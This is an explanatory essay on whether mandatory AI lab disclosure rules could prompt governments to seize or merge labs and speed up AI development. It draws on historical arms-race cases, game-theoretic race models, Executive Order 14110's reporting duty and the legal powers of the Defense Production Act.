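# Could AI transparency rules lead to nationalised labs and faster AI development?

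## What the worry says and the terms it uses

An AI transparency rule legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose information about those models, their risks, the companies' safety plans or incidents involving the models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs. Some rules require labs to publish the information, while others require government-only disclosure, meaning that labs give it to an official body that keeps it from the public. Supporters want such rules because outsiders otherwise have little way to check what risks a lab is taking, and because a government that learns of a danger early has more time to act.

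The worry is that officials who read about a very capable model may decide it is a weapon. They may then take over the lab, or merge several labs, and push the work forward faster than the companies would have. In that case, a rule meant to make AI development safer would have sped it up.

One of the plainest statements of this worry is an October 2024 forum comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It appears under Stein-Perlman's *What AI companies should do* (2024), a post listing steps that a responsible lab should take without waiting for a law. A commenter called Orpheus16 had argued that most kinds of transparency have little downside for a lab, and that a main downside was the chance of regulation once the government understood how dangerous insiders expect AI to be. Greenblatt replied that a better-informed government might also mean labs being "merged as part of a national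 program to advance capabilities more quickly". Greenblatt mentioned this in passing, as one way things could go wrong from a lab's point of view, and still thought that informing the government was probably good. Orpheus16 became less certain, but still saw regulation as the main downside.

### The four steps

In an invented example of how this could happen, a lab called Northgate finishes training a model in March and plans to sell it from June. In testing, Northgate's staff find that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The law gives them fifteen days to report any such ability to a national AI safety office, and they file on time. The two people who read the report know little about hacking, so they pass it to colleagues in the defence ministry. Those colleagues ask why a private company has this tool when the state's own cyber unit does not, and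 how soon a rival power will have one. By May the ministry wants exclusive use of the model, but Northgate refuses. The government then uses emergency powers to put Northgate's computing power under a defence programme and adds the chips and staff of two competitors. It orders the next model, which Northgate had planned for the following summer, to be finished by the end of the year.

The worry, put as an argument, makes four claims:

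Step 1: Disclosure informs the state of something that matters to national power.

Step 2: The state takes control of one or more labs because of what it has learned.

Step 3: Having taken control, the state merges the labs or puts them under its direction.

Step 4: The resulting state programme advances AI capabilities sooner than the labs would have done on their own.

All four have to hold, and each of them can fail.

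To inform a government, a report has to contain something of strategic interest and reach an influential official who understands and believes it. A defence ministry would be interested in a test result on hacking, but not in a lab's account of who signs off on a product launch. In the exchange with Greenblatt, Orpheus16 pointed out that a government doesn't need a lab's algorithmic secrets, and that the results of dangerous-capability tests would do the lab less harm if they leaked. That is a fair point about theft, since nobody can build a model from its test scores, but it is less reassuring about what governments might learn, because those scores are what would persuade an official that the model is worth having.

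The ministry might instead have responded to Northgate's report by delaying the launch, demanding better security or doing nothing. Stein-Perlman's post suggests that a lab close to AI that can replace top human scientists should tell the US government and persuade it to stop anyone from building far more powerful systems for a while. So for a government to move from knowing about a system to controlling it, officials must see it as an asset to hold and not only a hazard to limit. They also need legal powers (in the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes up most often) and a reason to think that an ordinary contract would not get them what they want.

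That last condition is harder to meet than the invented case suggests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, points out that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. It expects Washington to use indirect means for as long as it can. The essay does describe an escalation from mandatory reporting to government permission for some releases, then classified work and military dependence, with seizure only if these measures disappoint or a crisis strikes. The fact that reporting comes first does not show that it drives the later steps, as someone who fears transparency rules might conclude, because governments generally learn about a thing before they take it, whatever their reason for taking it.

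If the state takes control, it might use that control only for narrow purposes, such as keeping foreign spies out or vetoing a release, and leave the research alone. The worry is that it would run the research itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes what this might look like and calls it a "US National Project". The government takes increasingly direct control of AI development in the country, whether by centralising all the leading work, championing one developer or some other means, and then races ahead. Such a programme could involve consolidation, which means merging labs, or their staff and computing power, into fewer projects, but it could also consist of a single favoured lab working under state direction.

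### Why a takeover need not speed anything up

The final step in the worry is that nationalisation would speed up AI development. This would happen only if a state programme moved faster than labs that are already racing one another. People probably examine this step least. It looks obvious because states have money and can commandeer chips.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons why merging labs into a single project could speed up or slow down AI development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Pooling the computing power of several labs would let one project train larger models sooner. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought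 does not claim to know whether the overall effect would be faster or slower development. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

Whether a state takeover speeds up AI development also depends a lot on the government's motive, so an argument that a takeover would bring AI sooner is incomplete without considering it. A government could take over a lab in order to slow it down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project keep checking whether it can control systems more intelligent than humans, and stay free to turn away from rapid development if the evidence is bad. Barnett and Scher, who think a national race far too dangerous, still note that a later slowdown might be simpler to arrange with fewer developers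 to coordinate. None of this makes a cautious state programme likely, and a government that seized a lab out of fear of China would find it awkward to announce a pause.

### Ownership and control

People use "nationalisation" to mean very different things, which explains some of the disagreement about whether it is coming. Here it means that the state takes ownership of a lab or takes over its main decisions by law. "Soft nationalisation" means that the state gains more control over a lab through contracts, access rights, security rules and pressure, while the lab stays privately owned.

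A state can own part of an AI lab without controlling it, or control a lab without owning any of it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, discusses governments holding small stakes in AI companies, perhaps 1, 2 or 5 percent, without votes and inside a separate public fund. Such a stake would give a state part ownership of a lab but no say in how it is run. Kalash counts equity stakes, procurement and security vetoes as the beginnings of nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. Under the narrower definition used here, a passive stake is not a takeover, and it gives the state no way to speed up research.

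Northgate is the opposite case. The ministry decided what the company's chips would do without ever buying a share, and that is enough control to fit the worry. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and focuses on who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release. These are better things to watch than ownership alone, because someone who looked only for a change of owner would miss most of the ways a state could come to run a lab and would raise false alarms over small shareholdings.

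### Disclosure by law, by choice and by contact

"Transparency" also covers many things. A transparency rule is mandatory, so a lab that stays silent breaks the law. But labs also tell governments a good deal voluntarily, and a government learns as much this way as it would if the law required the disclosure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments. According to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), these included a promise to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments.

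A lab also makes a disclosure when it tells the press that its new model is too dangerous for general release. The Cairo Review argues that such a lab has already conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. Even a lab's policy positions can feed the demand for state control, without any reporting duty. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, opens the case for seizure with a proposal by Anthropic about how many deaths or serious injuries should lead regulators to block a model. Ackerman found the number, 50 people, outrageous.

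A government can also learn about a lab's models directly, through closer contact such as buying them, placing staff with the lab or getting pre-release access (an arrangement to test or use a model before the public can). This contact can grow where there is little interest in rules. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Contracts and testing may well do more than any filed report to make officials feel that they cannot do without a model. If this contact led to a takeover, it would be a mistake to blame a transparency law.

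### The counterfactual test

Even without mandatory reports, a government can learn about Northgate's model from the product launch in June, a leak, its own spies, a cloud company that rents Northgate its computers, or the chief executive's next interview. A transparency rule is therefore responsible only for the takeover risk it adds to what those sources would have produced anyway. If the chance of a takeover over some period is 20 percent without the rule and 21 percent with it, the rule accounts for one percentage point.

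Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a reporting rule tells officials something important that they would not otherwise have learned in time. Suppose also that this knowledge has a 5 percent chance of causing a takeover that would not have happened without it, that 60 percent of such takeovers lead to a state-directed programme, and that half of those programmes go faster than the labs would have. The combined chance is 0.45 percent, or about 1 in 220. Someone who thinks a faster race would be catastrophic may find that far too high. But the result depends heavily on the 5 percent, which is also the hardest of these figures to estimate.

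Timing complicates the test. Northgate's report gave the state the information about three months before the launch would have. If the ministry would have reacted the same way in June, the rule only brought the takeover forward and did not cause it. Three months is a fairly long time in AI, though it is short in most industries.

A report can also add something when the facts are already public. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea adds risk even if the idea is already known. Bostrom had in mind enemies searching through many possible ways of doing damage, but the point also applies to officials, who have far more to read than they can take in. They may overlook a rumour about a hacking model among hundreds of other items, but a signed statutory report sent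 to the right official is hard to ignore. So the test has to cover whether the rule changed what officials noticed and believed, as well as what they could have found out.

Secrecy also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because whoever discovers the attempt infers that the idea is valuable. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, military dependence on the models, a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and loss of visibility, meaning a large training run or a jump in ability that regulators learn about too late or cannot check for themselves. A government that feels deceived may take more control than one that was kept informed. A reporting rule can therefore lower the overall risk. To continue with the invented figures, suppose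 that surprises alone carry a 1 percent chance of an accelerating takeover, and that regular reporting halves it. The rule then removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.45, a net reduction of 0.05 points.

### Why some people want a takeover

The worry depends on a takeover being bad, which not everyone accepts. One reason to favour a takeover is security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that a national project may be the most secure way to build advanced AI, since a state can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and networks. The paper also warns that such a project would concentrate power and might lead other states to race. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) recommends almost everything that the worry treats as a danger, including openness between government and industry, faster adoption of AI in defence and, if necessary,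 nationalisation.

On the left, the case for nationalisation is mostly about who holds power. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while people's jobs and freedom are at stake, and in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), insists on expropriation without a bailout for the owners. Others want the public to share in the profits. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to partial government ownership. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes state control, lists job protection and wealth-sharing among the usual arguments for it, alongside safety and security.

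Some of these motives depend on disclosure more than others. A defence official who wants a model for its hacking ability must first learn of that ability, perhaps from a mandatory report. A politician who wants a share of the profits doesn't need such a report, because newspapers already publish the company's valuation.

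## Before 2023: does telling governments about AI speed up a race?

The fear that warning a government could start an arms race is older than modern AI, and people who hold it are usually thinking of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By 1939 scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. That August, he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. In it, they warned that a bomb might be possible and urged the government to support American research on uranium.

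The letter did not lead directly to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which secured $6,000 for experiments, and progress was slow for about two years. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and that October Roosevelt approved an atomic programme. The army took charge in 1942, and the project used about 0.4 percent of US national output at its peak.

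Between the letter and the programme, scientists had become much surer that a bomb would work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take. This matters for AI disclosure because a lab's report that its model has broken into a test network is closer to the British finding than to Einstein's letter.

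The second case is the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". That November the Gaither Report, written by outside experts for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. But in 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about 40.

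### Would better information have stopped them?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2022 that both of these sprints rested on a false belief about the rival. Germany decided in June 1942 not to attempt a bomb programme on the American scale, partly because it would have taken three or four years and used scarce materials and workers. The Soviets decided in 1958 against a rapid missile build-up. In Belfield's view, the Americans were racing nobody and mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and five years for the missiles. Those figures are guesses, but Congress seems unlikely to have funded either effort so generously without a feared enemy.

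Belfield advises making sure there is a race before joining one. Checking would probably not have helped at the start of the atomic bomb programme, because Roosevelt approved it eight months before Germany made its own decision. Even perfect intelligence would have shown only that the Germans were undecided. Better information could have mattered later, but by then the project was hard to stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and left. Other scientists at Los Alamos could have learned the same thing, but none resigned over it. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

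The missile gap is a better case for Belfield, because the belief in a gap was always false and some people in the army and navy doubted it at the time. Secrecy helped keep their doubts from spreading. But the correct count came late and did not end the build-up. The United States went from about 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965.

Accurate information can also fail because the other side doesn't believe it. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did. The Soviet leadership assumed the Americans would cheat, and went on to run the largest bioweapons programme in history.

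These cases are also an imperfect guide to transparency rules because the mistakes were about a rival, whereas governments would learn about their own companies from a transparency rule. The ministry would learn from Northgate's report that an American lab has a powerful hacking model, but not whether a Chinese lab has one. Officials would have to guess, and in 1939 and 1957 officials in that position assumed the worst. A disclosure rule might therefore be safer if the government also had good intelligence about foreign AI.

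### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

The bomb and the missile gap are only two cases, so some researchers have tried to work out how information affects races in general. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When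 e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own, at three levels of information. Each team knows nobody's capability (not even its own), only its own, or everyone's.

With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, both teams stay completely safe if neither knows anything, because cutting safety would gain them nothing. If one team cut its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, a loss of about 5 points.

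If each team knows its own capability, the equilibrium safety level in this example is half that capability. A weak team takes more risks because it seldom wins. The extra danger therefore seldom makes it worse off, while the extra speed might win it the race.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team is willing to drop all its precautions, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead in capability. A team with a capability of 1.2 facing one with 0.9 is therefore limited to a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

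The chance of disaster for that pair, for a less equal pair and on average works out from the paper's formulas as follows:

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.2 and 0.9 | Capabilities 1.8 and 0.5 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Public knowledge makes the close race much more dangerous and the unequal race completely safe. On average it increases the danger, because the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions only a quarter of the time. But Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly speeds up development.

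The paper's most striking result, that teams are safest when they know nothing, is its least useful today. The paper defends the assumption that teams know nothing on the grounds that researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now have benchmark scores for their own models and their rivals'. The more realistic comparison is between private and public knowledge, where the difference in this example is 9 percentage points.

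### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong because research involves luck, so they built a version for two states in which the weaker state sometimes wins.

They added a number, m, for the "decisiveness" of the race, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If the two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is

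exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)],

where exp is the exponential function. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 86 percent when m is 6, and more than 99 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the paper's plotted example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is usually safer, though both cases are safe when luck decides nearly everything, because cutting corners then gains almost nothing.

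Public knowledge of states' capabilities has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, while states that find they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. When luck plays little part in the race, a small cut in safety can decide who wins, so the danger from close rivals is severe. As luck becomes more important, the same cut improves a state's chances less, and rivals who know they are close restore their precautions quickly. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. A weak state never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks, and it wins more often as the role of luck grows.

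Whether openness would make an AI race safer therefore depends partly on how AI advances. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, suggested that a race is more decisive if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithm will work. Labs' spending on chips suggests they expect computing power to matter a great deal. If they are right and the leaders are close, revealing who is ahead could be dangerous.

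The published paper compares the model with historical cases. Eisenhower had not been in a hurry, but he gave the American satellite programme a higher priority after Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons are open about their nuclear work and don't try to catch up. The paper uses the missile gap as an example of private knowledge making a race worse, because the Americans could not see how few missiles the Soviets had.

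All four cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen as illustrations and other things could explain each one. Under the treaty, for instance, states get help with civilian nuclear power, and cheats face the threat of retaliation. The missile gap fits only loosely, because states in the model may be uncertain about a rival but are never deceived, whereas Khrushchev was bluffing.

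### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a government that can take over the racers, though the worry about transparency rules is mainly about such a takeover. The number of competitors is fixed, and none of them can buy, merge with or commandeer another. If Northgate sent a confidential report to a safety office, nothing would change in either model, because no competitor would learn anything.

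In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because more teams usually mean more danger. The paper gives the best-known argument against sharing information, but it also gives an argument for consolidation, which people who fear a state takeover regard as part of the danger.

The same formulas give a rough idea of what a merger might do. Suppose there are five labs, their capabilities are public, µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 45 percent. If governments merged the labs into two national projects and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance would fall to 23 percent. But if national rivalry raised enmity to 1, it would be 42 percent, almost as high as before the merger. This is only an illustration, because it leaves out the extra capability a merged project might have. It suggests that a merger that ends a race between companies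 could be much less useful if it starts a fiercer one between countries.

The models also calculate the probability of a disaster without estimating when anyone would finish the race. So although they can support the claim that information leads racers to take more risks, they cannot show that a state programme would bring powerful AI sooner.

Finally, in both models, information shows who is ahead but doesn't help others catch up. The Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, did help the Soviet Union catch up. The US government released it five days after bombing Hiroshima, partly because officials thought the public in a democracy should know about nuclear weapons and partly to make clear what people could and could not discuss. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a list of problems to solve, and spies supplied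 much of what it left out. The Soviets would probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but the case is a good reason to keep technical methods out of what labs publish.

### The belief that Washington was better left alone

Some people in AI safety concluded from this kind of reasoning that they should avoid drawing the government's attention to AI. In a May 2025 talk, Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, said that many people, including some in the room, had until recently thought it dangerous to engage Washington on AGI, calling it an "info hazard" that might speed up the risks they feared. Beall thought this was an unfortunate choice that had left many officials unaware that AGI could come soon.

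People at the time wrote more hesitantly than that. One early source is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik. A friend had told Tomasik that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety work. Tomasik was worried enough to ask people privately before posting the essay on a forum.

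There was some evidence for the friend's view. The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI. They agreed it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This was an informal conversation, not a survey, but these people had military training, and when told about the danger they thought first of the rival. Tomasik also expected the American military to eventually confiscate the leading project from a company such as Google or Facebook, if the military was not already ahead in secret.

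Even so, Tomasik leaned towards speaking openly. The basic idea was already in popular films, so there was little to hide. Governments could not agree on restrictions or ways to verify them without understanding the technology. And if they began thinking about it decades in advance, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. The last argument was good in 2013, but it gets weaker as the technology gets closer, and it barely applies to a report that officials receive three months before a product launch.

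By 2017 many people working on AI policy were cautious, mostly about proposing laws. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, described a "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policies too early, apart from a few safe recommendations such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that policies are hard to reverse and that it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". Flynn had also heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad.

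The same post still advised readers to seek influential jobs in government, especially the US federal government, so that they would be ready once it was clearer what to do. One reader objected that certainty might never come and that waiting also had downsides. Flynn's post is now labelled as no longer endorsed by its author.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), a careers guide revised in 2023, argued more directly for getting involved, recommending that Americans build careers in AI policy. It accepted that governments could contribute to a race and that mistaken beliefs about one could make it worse, as they had in the Cold War. But governments could also prevent a race, and the guide expected the US government to be heavily involved in AI whatever anyone did. If so, it was better to have people in government who understood the risks. Staying quiet could at most delay the government's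 interest, and officials might then learn about AI from someone who wanted to sell it to them.

It is hard to tell whether the caution made much difference. Few American politicians talked about AGI before 2023, which fits both Beall's account and the simpler explanation that AI did not yet seem urgent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let officials see for themselves what the technology could do.

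## 2023 to January 2025: the first US reporting duty and the powers to take over a lab

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first US transparency rule for AI labs. Executive orders are instructions to federal agencies that a president can issue without a vote in Congress and the next president can cancel the same way. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

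These companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued testing guidance, this covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the order never required a company to run particular tests, so a lab that had not tested whether its model could hack could honestly report nothing about it.

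The order's reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In 2023, reaching that speed took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, so five weeks is more realistic.

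On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note published that day by the law firm Akin Gump, described the aim as access to key information about some of the labs' most sensitive projects. In September, the department proposed a permanent rule that would have changed some details.

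| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second, within one data centre | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no single-site condition |
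| Timing | "Ongoing" | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

After each notice, Commerce would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and noted that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked Commerce to also make labs disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it.

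### Safety reports under a defence law

Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the order named no specific power within the Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the Act did not authorise the reporting duty, but no court settled the question.

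The choice of law affected the official reasons for collecting the reports. In January 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Carrier Management (2024). But the proposed rule had to fit a law about defence production. The rule's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) starts with aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. It argues that the government must be ready to ensure that the defence industry can get the labs' models, and that the reports would help officials decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, took this to suggest possible government funding.

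The government itself said that a report on a model's dangers could also help officials decide whether to speed up work on such models, which is close to what people who worry about transparency rules fear. Lawyers may have chosen this wording mainly to satisfy the Act, and the government's explanation also discusses accidents, theft and misuse at length. Still, a later administration that wanted to use the reports to promote AI development could have cited that wording.

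The Act treats such reports as confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This protects a lab against publication but does little to keep the information from the military. Commerce planned to collect the reports through an existing survey programme, which it runs at the request of the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies. Neither the order nor the proposed rule barred the use of the reports for purposes other than safety oversight. The order did set such a limit elsewhere, directing the Energy Department to develop its tests for nuclear, biological and similar threats "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats".

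### What came of the reports

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that the labs gave the department their red-team results, training plans and lists of large clusters. It gives no example of a decision that officials based on this information, and no public evidence connects the reports to a takeover, a merger or a forced contract.

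The government moved closer to the labs in 2024. Commerce's new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two of them for access to their models before release, and in an October national security memorandum the White House pressed defence and intelligence agencies to use more AI. The reports may have encouraged this, but the testing agreements were voluntary and the military had been interested in AI long before the survey.

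On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump cancelled the order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This was less than a year after the first survey, and Commerce had not finalised its proposed rule.

The reporting duty was in force too briefly to show that reporting is safe. Few models were near the threshold, none of them could do what Northgate's can, and any influence the reports had inside the government could have stayed secret. But the repeal is some evidence against the worry that reporting leads to government control. The new administration ended the duty on its first day, and it would probably have kept the reports if it had seen them as a step towards controlling the labs.

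### Orders, money and information

Officials who learn something alarming still need a legal power to act on it. The Center for American Progress's *The White House* (2024), a think tank's list of tools for AI policy, includes federal contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers. The Defense Production Act is the broadest of these. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three surviving parts, Titles I, III and VII.

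Title I lets the president make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders. If Northgate were an American lab, the military could probably use this to get an existing model ahead of other customers. Ordering a new model would be harder, because Commerce's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, but it is still unclear how the Act would have applied, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former lab engineer.

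The same title lets the president control who gets scarce materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the government might use this power to take all the computing power needed for the largest training runs. Nobody outside a state programme could then train a leading model, although the labs would still belong to their shareholders. Whether courts would accept this is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

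Reports on computing clusters would help a president use this power by showing what the government could take and where it is. A red-team result showing that a model can break into military networks would support a finding that computing power is essential to defence. But the president could make that finding without a lab's report, and chipmakers' sales records would reveal many of the clusters.

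Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money for national defence through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, and recent presidents have read "national defence" very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, out of a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. AI data centres would seem to qualify at least as easily. A billion dollars is small for the leading labs, but the Pentagon has asked for about $30 billion under the Act for the 2027 financial year.

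Subsidies could lead more directly to the faster AI development people fear, because they don't require a takeover or a merger. The proposed reporting rule was more closely tied to subsidies than to the government's other powers, since Commerce wanted the reports partly to judge whether development needed stimulating. But a government could also subsidise AI without such reports, for example in response to lobbying.

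Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what American industry can do for defence. This weakens the case that a transparency rule adds much risk, because a government that suspects a lab has something valuable can ask about it without a transparency law. A routine report matters most when officials would not otherwise have known what to ask.

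Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements for defence purposes, with some protection from competition law. Labs could lawfully consolidate in part by using these agreements to pool chips or research, though the government could not force them to join. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section on these agreements among the few that never expire.

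Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. During a lapse in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026, though Roll Call reported that the administration was still announcing awards under the Act in October. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. The bill would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

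The Act no longer lets the government take a company's property. Title II of the 1950 version did, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Selective Service Act, the 1948 conscription law, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles or materials meant only for the armed forces. Congress wrote that power for factories, and it is uncertain whether an AI model counts as an article. The military could learn from a lab's report what to order, but the seizure power would apply only after the lab refused the order.

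### Emergency powers, secrecy and new laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The government could use it to stop a lab from serving certain foreign customers or taking their money, but not to run an American lab. The law allows the government to confiscate property only from foreigners involved in an attack on the United States or in armed hostilities against it.

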